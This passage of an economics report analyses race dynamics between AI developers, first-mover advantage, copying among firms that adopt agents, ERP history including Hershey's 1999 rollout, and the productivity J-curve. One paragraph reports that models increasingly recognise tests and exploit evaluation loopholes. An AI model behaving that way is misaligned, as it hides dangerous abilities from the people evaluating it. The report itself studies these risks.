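| Chance that an agent is unsafe | A race to the bottom can arise if $k$ is above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.61 | Too little early release |
| 60% | 0.75 | Too little early release |
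| 65% | 0.93 | Too little early release |
| 67–73% | Never | Too little early release |
| Above 73% | Never | No distortion: nobody releases early, and nobody should |

These percentages are so high only because $L$ is so small. With a larger loss, the same pattern would appear at lower risks. "Can arise" means the problem occurs for some combination of test quality and correlation. The table assumes that developers settle on the more profitable outcome whenever two are possible. Without that assumption, races become much more common and can occur even with independent risks. Independent risks can also produce too little early release if the first-mover advantage is small, because a developer may wait in the hope that its rival's agent will fail and it will get the whole market.

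"Nobody should" here means that the developers' joint profit is highest when neither releases early. Choi and colleagues show that society also does best when neither does, if a fault would do enormous damage to others and the second period doesn't matter much more than the first.

### How other models of AI races differ

Much of the literature on AI races is about how fast the most advanced companies develop AI, and about disasters that would end every company's profits. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at each moment how fast to advance, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of that maximum. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that rises with the gap. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate $a$ and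 shrinks with its rival's at rate $b$, where $a > b$.

If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each one's profit grows faster by $(1-g)(a-b)$. When the rate of disaster is below that, they race and cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, $(1-g)a$, because its restraint doesn't hold the rival back. Perpetual racing therefore remains stable unless the rate of disaster exceeds $(1-g)a$. Between the two limits, both racing and restraint are stable, much as in the refund example.

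Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective disaster rate of 0.9 and with $a=2$, $b=1$ and $g=0.5$, which put the range's limits at 0.5 and 1. If the rival never slows down, a leader that slows until the rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader would earn more by slowing at first than by racing from the start.

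Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can keep its newest models internal, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough, provided the disaster rate also stays below the upper limit however far capability advances. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model where stopping is permanent, they found that when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if the other did. If the firms can't observe each other well, each holds out for the other to stop first.

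In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) of Texas A&M University asks how much of the hurry comes from competition. (Joshua Gans, who wrote about learning from harm, is a different researcher.) In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for improving capability. Arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

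Labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it reduced total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting the money a month later. A lab racing against two others would require a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points, and the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5. In the calibrated model, racing labs get through the most dangerous stage in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this stage to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

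These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then chose the strength of the contest to match, so that choice largely determines the 7.5. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk if it is the first cause removed and 39% if it is the second, an average of 65%. With a starting risk of 25%, that average falls to 44%.

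Gan's result for a lab acting alone is closer to the developer's problem in the refund example. If one lab alone adopts the slow common pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

| Model | What each firm chooses | Who suffers when something goes wrong | What makes firms hurry |
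|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Release now or test first | Mainly the firm that released and its customers | Market share kept by the first to release |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of development, adjustable at any time | Both firms, permanently | Profit from capability, especially relative to the rival |
| Gan | A fixed share of computing power for research | All labs | A prize that favours early arrival, and counting only part of the hazard |

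The third column matters most for ordinary agents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other because a disaster caused by either would ruin both. But if one developer's refund agent pays the wrong people, its rival loses nothing and may gain customers. Unless a scandal puts airlines off all such products, developers of refund agents therefore hold back mainly because of their own expected losses, not the threat of shared ruin.

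The models also differ on whether impatient developers release earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cares more about the distant future is at least as willing to hold back, because the worst of the danger comes later in the race. Labs in Gan's model also slow down if they discount the future less. But in the release model with perfect tests, patience encourages racing, because the loss from early release comes before the gain in market share. In the refund example, the fear-driven race disappears if the developer values second-period money at less than 84% of first-period money.

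Adding rivals usually makes the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend the maximum of 95%. That rise depends on holding total hazard constant as labs join. If each new lab adds its own hazard, the share spent on capability research can fall, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

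A developer may also hurry to release because it distrusts its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines the "saviour premium" as a firm's extra incentive to deploy first when it believes its own safety standards are higher. The premium equals the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the safety difference the firm perceives. Because this perception can be wrong, two firms can each believe they are the safer one and both hurry to release for the sake of safety.

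### How much advantage the first agent keeps

Whether developers of agents face a race depends largely on $k$, which nobody seems to have measured. If the early developer locks in a fraction $s$ of customers before its rival arrives, and the two split the rest evenly, then $k=(1+s)/2$. In the example, the early developer would have to lock in about 34% of the market for the fear-driven race to occur, and about 67% for the unavoidable race.

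Choi and colleagues offer several reasons to expect a high $k$. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its product, which attracts more users. This feedback matters most for unusual requests, which are hard to anticipate before release. A lab with a better internal model can also use it to build the next one faster. An agent that has learned a customer's habits and fits into its daily work is expensive to replace. An early agent still on sale in the second period has also proved safe, and customers may pay for that record. This advantage would exist even if the developer learned nothing from its users.

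For business agents, switching costs are probably the most important of these. Hagiu, an economist who studies platforms, pointed out in 2024 lecture slides that a customised model improves as a company's employees use it, without those improvements passing into the general product. Switching therefore gets harder over time. An airline that has spent a year correcting its refund agent's reading of the fare rules would have to start again with a new supplier, unless it can take the corrections along. But this learning helps keep existing customers and does little to win new ones. Its effect on $k$ depends on how many airlines sign up during the head start, and if most are still running pilots, few will be locked in.

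There are also good reasons to doubt the advantage from data. Choi and colleagues report that Hagiu and Wright, in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025), argue that the feedback from users may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if a product soon has little left to learn. For example, after a refund agent has processed tens of thousands of requests, another thousand may teach it very little, and a rival could catch up quickly. In a separate article, *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?* (2025), Hagiu and Wright attribute ChatGPT's growth to its being a better product.

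Evidence from earlier technology markets is mixed. *Contested Ground* (2025) describes how search engines and social networks became hard to displace because they were free, user data improved them, and more users made them more useful to others. A summary of the research, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, suggests that these dynamics may not repeat in generative AI. Business agents differ in that companies usually pay for them, and one airline gains little directly from another's use of the same refund agent. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, goes further and calls regulators' concerns about control of data unjustified and overstated. Its argument against early antitrust intervention fits the centre's general outlook, though that doesn't make it wrong.

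Another reason for doubt is that agents are improving so fast that a developer that arrives half a year late may be selling a much better one. An airline that can easily change suppliers will then switch. An advantage based on data alone therefore looks weak for a narrow agent, but one based on switching costs could be strong where the agent is deeply embedded. The same developer might face a $k$ of 0.55 for a chat assistant and 0.85 for an agent connected to a customer's booking, payment and complaints systems. These values are guesses, but in the refund example 0.55 falls below the range where either outcome can occur and 0.85 falls above it.

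A developer acts on what it believes $k$ to be. If executives expect the first agent on the market to keep most of the customers, they will release early even if customers turn out to be willing to switch.

### What developers have done

Most public signs of haste are indirect. Outside testers have complained about shrinking access to models, and in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published his resignation letter. Choi and colleagues quote his statement that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The quoted passage does not mention rivals or testing, and the letter is only one person's account. The letter is still notable because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its handling of safety.

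A clearer example is a rule that OpenAI added in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The rule allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. In the model's terms, OpenAI would wait if its rival waited and reconsider if its rival released. Such a rule can support restraint, because a rival that knows about it may expect to gain little lead by going first. It can also allow one careless release to lower standards at several companies. The clause shows that OpenAI considered the situation likely enough to plan for, but not that it has ever loosened a safeguard for this reason.

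Testing has become less informative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They also report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary. When tests in 2025 could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, several companies released the models with additional safeguards. The two-firm model does not include this option, which lets a developer keep its place in the market while reducing $L$ or the chance of a fault. The airline makes a similar choice if it switches on its agent but sends large refunds to staff.

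Developers have also held back. Anthropic limited its release of Claude Mythos, and OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. Both halts were short, and halting training is not the same as delaying a release. Still, OpenAI would probably not have stopped twice in two months if it believed that any delay would lose the market to a rival. The halts fit a modest first-mover advantage better than an overwhelming one, at least over a matter of weeks.

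Some people in the industry have asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support, as did Elon Musk. We would expect firms in the bad outcome of the refund example to support a shared slowdown, since each would gain from a delay that applied to both. These statements are weaker evidence that any of the companies would slow down alone.

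Amodei made a more detailed proposal in November 2026, and opponents called it regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention similar criticism of earlier proposals, that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. The two-firm model gives this criticism some support. In the refund example, an agreement to wait raises the developers' joint profit from 0.605 to 0.805, so they would want one even if they cared nothing about safety. But the increase comes partly from avoiding faulty releases, which also benefits customers. The developers' self-interest is therefore a reason to examine details such as whether a small new developer could afford to comply, but it doesn't show that the delay would do harm.

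On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight, but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Audits could reduce the danger at a given speed, though labs would offset part of the benefit by speeding up. If every lab had to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the racing labs in the model would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capability research, it would be 4%.

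## What enterprise software adoption shows about copying rivals

Companies that buy agents have rivals too. If two airlines announce that agents now handle their refunds, managers at a competing airline will probably feel some pressure to do the same. Whether they should depends on why their rivals' decision matters to them.

An airline may copy its rivals because it could otherwise lose business to them. A rival that saves money on refunds can cut its fares, and one that pays refunds within a minute may attract customers from an airline that takes a week. Moser (2011) warned in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return* that companies that invest too late risk losing customers, market share and returns. Managers may also infer that the agent works, since their rivals presumably tried it before buying it. They may also care about appearance, because investors and board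 members can take an agent as a sign of good management whatever it does for refunds.

All three motives lead to the same purchase, but they differ in what has to be visible. A rival's cheaper refunds hurt the airline even if the rival keeps its agent secret. To infer anything from its rivals, the airline has to see what they have done. An airline that cares about appearance needs investors to see its own agent, and a press release might be enough for that. The competitive loss also varies a lot with the task. It is probably small for refunds, which few passengers think about when they book, and larger for software development at a company whose rivals ship new features twice as fast.

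### How sensible firms can copy a mistake

Suppose a refund agent is equally likely to save airlines money or lose it, and any airline can run a pilot that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The airlines decide one after another. Each sees the earlier airlines' choices but not their pilot results, and adopts the agent if it seems more likely than not to save money. If the odds are even, the airline follows its own pilot. The table gives the probability an airline should assign to the agent saving money when every earlier airline has adopted it.

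| Earlier adopters | Own pilot succeeds | Own pilot fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 93% | 70% |
| 20 | 93% | 70% |

The third airline should adopt even if its own pilot program fails, because its rivals' two successes outweigh one failure. The fourth airline therefore can't infer from that decision whether the third airline's program succeeded. It faces the same choice as the third, as does every later airline. Economists call this an information cascade. Twenty adoptions in a row provide only as much evidence as the first two pilot programs, though they appear to provide much more.

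If the agent actually loses money, the first two pilots are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. When they disagree, their results cancel out and the next two airlines start afresh. The chance that the industry adopts the bad agent is therefore 9/58, or about 16%. If 21 airlines pooled their pilot results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Each airline acts sensibly, but the later ones disregard their own pilot results. By the same arithmetic, if the agent would have saved money, the chance that the whole industry rejects it is also about 16%.

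Cascades are fragile, and an airline's own trial of an agent can be enough to break one. If such trials are correct more than 84% of the time, the airline should trust a failed trial over any number of copied adoptions. News about results also helps, since other airlines learn more when a rival withdraws its agent after many complaints than they did when it bought the agent. An airline with mostly international bookings should also give less weight to a domestic carrier's choice, because domestic refunds are simpler.

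### Reputation, executive pay and fashionable technology

Fichman (2004), in *IT Innovation Research*, pointed out that most early research on why companies adopt information technology (IT) assumed they weighed costs and benefits. Ping Wang of the University of Maryland tested whether fashion also matters. A technology is in fashion, in this sense, while many people temporarily believe it is new, efficient and at the forefront of practice. In a separate article, Wang argued that the popularity of an idea in public discussion itself encourages companies to adopt the technology behind it.

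The main study, Wang's "Chasing the Hottest IT" (*MIS Quarterly*, 2010), covered 109 large American companies between 1994 and 2003 and eight technologies that had been fashionable, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship software. Wang measured how often the press mentioned each company alongside a technology that was gaining popularity and how much the company budgeted for such technologies, then compared both with what happened afterwards.

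Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, reported that a 1% rise in press mentions linking a company to a fashionable technology was associated with a 0.52% rise in its score on *Fortune*'s list of admired companies the following year. This held even if the company had not invested in the technology. The same 1% rise was associated with about 0.27% more pay for the chief executive. Each million dollars of investment was associated with about $45,000 more pay, regardless of the company's performance. Companies linked to technologies whose press coverage had peaked gained no reputation.

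Mentions alone made no difference to financial performance. Companies that invested more than their peers did worse in the following year but better by the third year. An executive could therefore be rewarded for adopting a technology while the disruption was still hurting the company's results, and before anyone knew whether the purchase had worked.

These are associations, and they might arise because increasingly successful companies get more press coverage, more admiration and bigger technology budgets. One of the figures also cannot hold for large investments, so the direction of the results is more believable than their size. Wang linked each million dollars of investment to 0.66 points of reputation on a scale from 1 to 10, and at that rate 15 million dollars would move a company from the bottom of the scale past the top.

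The third-year improvement suggests that managers can buy a technology just because it is fashionable and still benefit from it, at least among large companies that could afford a bad year. Most of the eight technologies became part of everyday work. Wang contrasts them with management fashions such as quality circles, which many companies dropped with little to show for them.

### What companies gained from ERP systems

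Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs a company's orders, stock, production, accounts and staff records on one shared system. Thousands of companies installed it in the 1990s, and researchers have studied the results in some detail. Their findings give a rough idea of whether companies that followed others in adopting it were making a mistake.

*Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) matched the 1986 to 1998 American sales records of SAP, the largest seller of this software, with the accounts of listed companies. The data comprised 24,037 yearly observations, 4,069 of them from about 350 adopters. After controlling for industry and year, the researchers found that adopters were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive than other companies, depending on the measure. Adopters' stock market value was also about 13% higher relative to their assets, but this gap shrank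 to under 3% among the largest companies once the researchers also controlled for spending on computers.

Better companies may have been more likely to buy ERP. To check, Hitt and colleagues compared each adopter with itself over time. Value added for given labour and capital rose by 3.6% during installation and fell by 4.7% after it, leaving a net change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Market value was 7.9% higher at the end than before the project began. The data stopped too soon after installation to show long-run effects, and the team called reverse causality a significant concern. SAP supplied the records, and Wu was his college's liaison with the company. These ties call for some caution, though a study meant to flatter SAP would be unlikely to report a fall in productivity after installation.

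Later studies disagree about shareholders' gains. Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) examined 186 announcements of ERP projects, 140 of supply-chain systems and 80 of customer-relationship systems. For ERP, they found some evidence of better profitability but none of better stock returns. *Measuring The Impact Of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems On Shareholder Value*, a study of 145 companies that installed ERP between 1994 and 2003, instead found unusually high returns for five years. The small samples and different ways of choosing comparison companies make it hard to say which is right.

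There is a little evidence on the followers. Ho, Liu and Tsay (2008), in *Further evidence on financial analysts' reaction to enterprise resource planning implementation announcements*, found weak signs that analysts responded less favourably to companies that adopted the software in the middle of the wave than to early or late adopters. They suggest that many companies in the middle were replacing old software that might misread dates in 2000 (the Y2K problem). Analysts may therefore have been marking companies down for buying to meet a deadline, so the result is weak evidence about copying itself.

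The average ERP buyer probably did not regret the purchase, but some projects went very badly. Hitt and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 90% of installations finished late or over budget, and the drug distributor FoxMeyer blamed its SAP project for its bankruptcy.

### Hershey's rushed rollout in 1999

The chocolate maker Hershey began replacing its computer systems in 1996. According to *Corporate-wide initiatives*, a passage in Hershey Foods' 1997 annual report, the project had a budget of about $80 million, was meant to give the company a competitive advantage, and would be fully running during 1999. A *Wall Street Journal* story, copied to a mailing list in Wesloskie's *Who's going to call Hesheys?* (1999), reported that retailers were demanding more precise deliveries so that they could hold less stock, and that Hershey's old system had Y2K problems. None of these accounts suggests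 that Hershey was imitating another confectioner, so the case is evidence about haste under commercial pressure in general.

The trade magazine Manufacturing Automation reports that Hershey demanded installation in 30 months, although the recommended time was 48. The project also combined SAP's software with packages from two other companies, Siebel for sales and Manugistics for logistics. Hershey switched on the purchasing, accounting and factory-stock functions in January 1999. It had planned to finish in April but fell three months behind. The remaining functions, which handled customers' orders, billing, transport and communication with warehouses, went live on 5 July, just as retailers began ordering for Halloween.

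Hershey couldn't fill all its orders on time. One cause, according to SupplyChainBrain, was that staff had always put seasonal candy stock wherever there was room, including spare rooms in the factory. Nobody had listed these rooms as storage in the new system, so the software had no record of the candy in them. The magazine CFO described warehouses full of undelivered Kisses and Twizzlers while Walmart and Kmart bought extra candy from Mars and Nestlé. On 13 September, Hershey Foods warned in its *Form 8-K* (1999) that its profit per share for the year would be 8% to 10% below the $2.40 it had forecast. It expected to be back on schedule by mid to late October, too late for much of the Halloween trade.

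Hershey Foods' *Form 10-Q* (1999), the report for that quarter, shows that sales fell 12.4% on the year before, from $1,217 million to $1,067 million, and net income fell 18.6%. The magazine Baseline later put the lost sales at about $150 million, which matches the quarter's whole decline, but part of that decline came from Hershey's sale of its pasta business in January. Hershey Foods' *Proxy Statement*, sent to shareholders the next March, gives a full-year fall of 2.8%, or about $114 million, excluding pasta and a former Russian business. That fall also had other causes, including overstocked retailers early in the year and a shortage of shipping capacity. But sales might have grown if the system had worked, so the damage could be larger than the fall. The expected cost of the system, including repairs, had risen to $115–120 million.

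Hershey kept the new system and fixed it in use, and may have had little choice. The quarterly report gives a Y2K repair budget only for the systems that Hershey was not replacing, which suggests that the old order system might not have worked after December. The deadline made the deployment nearly irreversible, so Hershey needed to be much surer of the system before going live.

Hershey recovered fairly quickly. Its net income in the third quarter of 2000 was $107.4 million (Just Food, 2000), almost exactly the same as two years earlier. In 2002 it completed an upgrade of the same software on schedule and under budget.

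Other companies handled similar projects better. The oil company Amoco installed SAP's software in 17 business groups through five launches over more than two years, and added no other packages at the same time. CFO reports that Amoco had problems but no disruption on Hershey's scale. A slow rollout isn't always necessary, though. ADC, a telecommunications equipment maker, switched everything on at once and finished on time and under budget. ADC's head of IT advised going live after the first month of a quarter, because it takes three to six weeks to find and fix the faults. Hershey's original April date would have fitted that advice reasonably well.

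### How many companies adopt AI because rivals have

In a 2026 survey by the software company Orgvue, 57% of organisations said they had deployed AI mainly because their competitors had, rather than because they had a strategy for it. ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* (2026) reports that the survey covered the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, where 92% of firms had invested in AI over the previous year. It also reports that 78% had seen AI projects fail or get stuck at the pilot stage, with outright failures at 35%.

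Orgvue published these results about its own market. It sells workforce planning software, and its chief executive called failed deployments "a workforce design problem". ITPro does not give the number of respondents or name a polling firm. The question concerned AI in general, so the results would cover writing assistants as well as agents that send refunds.

The answer also doesn't show which motive a company had. A company losing customers to a better-equipped rival could truthfully choose it, and so could one that wanted something to show its board. Only 23% said they feared being left behind if they did not understand the technology better, which is surprisingly low if competitive loss was driving most of the 57%. To separate the motives, a researcher would need to know when each firm adopted, what it could see of its rivals at the time, and how its customers responded. This kind of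 survey can't provide that information, though it suggests many managers are willing to admit to copying.

If they are right about themselves, their decisions are poor evidence for anyone else, because rivals can learn less from a purchase when more firms buy agents for appearance. Suppose 57% of airlines would adopt a refund agent whatever their pilots showed, and the rest follow their pilots as before. Two adoptions now raise the chance that the agent saves money from 50% to only 61%, instead of 84%. A third airline whose pilot fails should put the chance at 40% and stay out. It would take at least four adoptions in a row to outweigh one failed pilot.

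### The case that firms adopt too slowly

Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of business leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have agents doing substantial work beyond what a chatbot does. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, attributes the gap to uncertain returns, weak controls and confusion over which product to choose. It sells advice on these problems and so may have an interest in emphasizing them, but Gartner's finding that only 15% of managers were even considering fully autonomous agents also suggests that reliance on agents is limited.

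*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has better data, but for an earlier period. It used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing establishments. Only 22.8% reported any use of AI as of 2021, and the share was far lower when weighted by how intensively they used it. Size and structured management of production predicted use, but a plant's earlier productivity did not. Plants most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers. These figures show how slowly an earlier kind of AI spread, but they predate today's agents and cover only manufacturing, so we can't use them to estimate how many small firms use agents now.

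Slow adoption can be appropriate, since a plant with no suitable use for AI is right not to buy it. But the cascade example shows how firms could also hold back from an agent that would benefit them. Suppose a faulty agent costs three times what a sound one saves, as in the earlier examples, and airlines can't withdraw it. A successful pilot leaves a 30% risk of a fault, which is above the 25% limit, so the first airline stays out. The next airline can't infer the pilot's result from that decision, so it faces the same odds. No airline ever adopts the agent, even if every pilot succeeds.

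If the airlines can withdraw a faulty agent after the first of two periods, the limit rises to 40% and the first airline with a successful pilot program goes ahead. Later airlines can then learn from what happens to it. Easy rollback therefore protects the airline that uses it and helps the whole industry get started.

Late adopters have an advantage because they can learn from earlier failures. A company installing ERP in 2000 could read about Hershey and avoid launching three packages before its busiest season. Investors seem to have treated such failures as avoidable, since *A Note On Market Reactions To Relatively Recent ERP Announcements* found that share prices still responded positively to ERP plans after the bad publicity of 1999, although the evidence was less conclusive than before. But companies do not like to share their mistakes. According to Baseline, Hershey refused repeated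 requests for interviews and asked SAP and the consultancy Accenture not to talk either. And if every airline waits for another's failures, there will be none to learn from, much as two developers can each wait for the other to release.

### Where ERP is a poor guide to agents

A typical ERP system in Hitt and colleagues' account cost about $15 million, took 21 months to install and began to pay off after 31 months. A company can often try an agent within weeks for a small fraction of the cost. Mistakenly copying a rival is therefore cheaper and easier to undo, so early adoption is more reasonable than the ERP record suggests. But companies can also buy agents for appearance more easily, because a small trial is enough for an announcement.

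An ERP buyer that waited a year, however, got a broadly similar product, whereas a company that waits a year for an AI agent can get a far better one, as the Remote Labor Index results suggest. Because agents change so quickly, evidence from rivals also goes out of date faster. An airline that rejected agents in 2025 because two competitors' trials had failed would have little reason to rely on those trials now. And a rival's success with one model does not guarantee that the next model will behave the same way.

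Faults in AI agents may also take longer to notice than faults in ERP systems. Retailers noticed missing candy within weeks, but an agent's occasional wrong payments can go unnoticed for much longer. A first quarter without visible problems is therefore weaker evidence that a rival's agent is working than it would have been for an ERP system.

The difference in cost could also be smaller than it looks. Software licences made up only about 16% of the cost of a typical ERP project, while consultants took 60%, much of it for adapting the software and the company's procedures to each other. Forrester argues that adding agents to existing procedures saves time on single tasks, but that larger gains require companies to rebuild the work around them. An airline that has rebuilt its refund department around an agent is much closer to Hershey's position in July 1999 than one that has only switched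 the agent on.

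## Why gains from agents arrive late and are hard to measure

An airline that rebuilds its refund department around an agent pays for the rebuilding before it collects the savings. Staff have to learn when to trust the agent, someone has to clean up the booking data, and managers have to rewrite procedures. Meanwhile, the department may process fewer refunds per employee. The accounts show this lost output but not the value of the new skills, cleaner data and revised procedures, so even a good agent can look like a bad purchase for a while.

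Economists ran into the same problem with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies were buying computers in large numbers, yet productivity growth had slowed, a mismatch that became known as the productivity paradox. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this is a normal stage in the spread of any technology that companies have to reorganise themselves to use. Factories, for example, took a generation to work out new layouts for electric power. The paper's productivity J-curve is a fall in measured productivity after adoption, followed by a rise above the starting level.

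The paper's immediate concern was the slow growth of the 2010s, for which there were other explanations. Some economists thought the promise of the new technology was unfounded. Others thought the statistics missed the value of free digital goods, though Syverson had found that error too small to explain the slowdown.

### How hidden spending bends measured productivity

Statisticians usually calculate productivity growth as whatever remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

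$$g_A = g_Y - s_K g_K - s_N g_N$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_N$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. The calculation is inaccurate when a firm uses some of its inputs to make something that nobody counts. Training and new procedures are assets because they cost money now and bring in money later, but they rarely appear on a balance sheet.

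Suppose the refund department has 100 staff, each of whom normally produces one unit of output a year. Over three years, the airline moves 12, then 8, then 4 of them to set-up work, such as training colleagues and rewriting procedures. Each person-year of set-up work adds a quarter of a unit of output in each of the next five years. This is a decent but unexceptional return of about 8% a year.

| Year | Staff on set-up work | Output of the other staff | Extra output from earlier set-up work | Measured output |
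|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| 2 | 8 | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 5 | 101 |
| 4–6 | 0 | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 103 |

Measured productivity falls by 12%, recovers in the third year and peaks 6% above its starting level. But if the accounts counted set-up work as output when staff did it and as capital afterwards, productivity would stay at 100 every year. In year 2, for example, they would add the 8 units of set-up work and subtract the 3 units that came from earlier set-up work. Even this mediocre investment produces a J-curve, so a J-curve is evidence that a firm invested, but not that it invested well.

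Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error in measured growth. If $K_h$ is the stock of hidden assets, $r$ is its yearly return and $I_h$ is the yearly spending on new ones, then

$$g_{\text{measured}}-g_{\text{true}}=\frac{rK_h}{Y}\,g_{K_h}-\frac{I_h}{Y}\,g_{I_h}$$

Between years 3 and 4, the hidden stock grows by 20%, from 20 person-years to 24, and set-up work falls by 100%. In year 3, the stock contributed 5 of the 101 units of output, and set-up work used up another 4. The error is (5/101 × 20%) + (4/101 × 100%), or about 5%, which accounts for the entire rise from 101 to 106. The error disappears once hidden spending and the hidden stock grow at the same rate.

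*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson) estimates the size of hidden assets across the economy by comparing companies' stock market value with the assets on their books. An earlier study it cites found as much as $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computer equipment. The journal version, published in 2021, calculates that counting the hidden assets tied to computers and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. It describes the effects of AI at that time as "small but growing". The method relies on investors pricing companies correctly. In a stock market boom, it would count some of investors' enthusiasm as hidden assets, so it would be a risky way to judge today's spending on AI.

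### What happened in American factories

National figures can't show whether individual companies go through a dip. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for one in two datasets. The first is the 2021 Census Bureau survey that also supplied their adoption figures. The second covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017 and follows them to 2021. They studied industrial AI, such as cameras that spot defects and systems that predict when machines need maintenance, not language-model agents. Brynjolfsson is one of the four authors, so this is not an independent test of the theory, and the December 2025 draft is marked preliminary.

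The team scored how heavily each plant or firm used AI and estimated how a one-standard-deviation increase in use affected productivity, after allowing for labour, capital and many other differences.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants with similar plants, 2021 | −1.3% |
| Firms with themselves, 2012 to 2017 | About −2% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, 2021 | About −44% |

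Plants that used more AI were less productive than other plants of similar size, industry and equipment. After adjusting for size and industry alone, there was no difference. With no adjustments, the plants that used more AI looked more productive, so a manager who looked only at which plants had AI would have concluded that it was already raising productivity.

The smaller estimates are a better guide to the typical early loss than the 44% figure, which applies to the roughly 3% of plants that used AI heavily but would not have done so without AI expertise. Its 95% range is also wide, from roughly 13% to 65%. The estimate comes from comparing plants that reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants that didn't, and it assumes that this expertise affects productivity only through AI use. Plants that reported no shortage of expertise scored only 0.08 standard deviations higher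 on AI use, and their output was about 6% lower than that of otherwise similar plants. Because the method attributes the whole output gap to that small difference in AI use, it would magnify the effect of any other weakness at those plants about twelvefold.

McElheran and colleagues used the same method to estimate a productivity loss of 68% at plants at least 25 years old, and found no clear effect at younger ones. The size of that loss is as doubtful as the 44%, but the data on firms show a similar pattern. The estimated coefficients imply that AI helped firms younger than about 13 years and hurt older ones. Firms trying to grow by entering new markets also lost less than others.

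Older plants dropped management practices that had worked, such as having front-line staff review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets. This can explain about half of those plants' loss. Plants also built up more unfinished goods and bought more robots, both signs of real disruption. The team therefore attributes the dip to costly adjustment and not just to bad measurement. This matters for the J-curve because abandoning a useful routine may give a firm nothing in return, whereas moving staff to set-up work gives it an asset.

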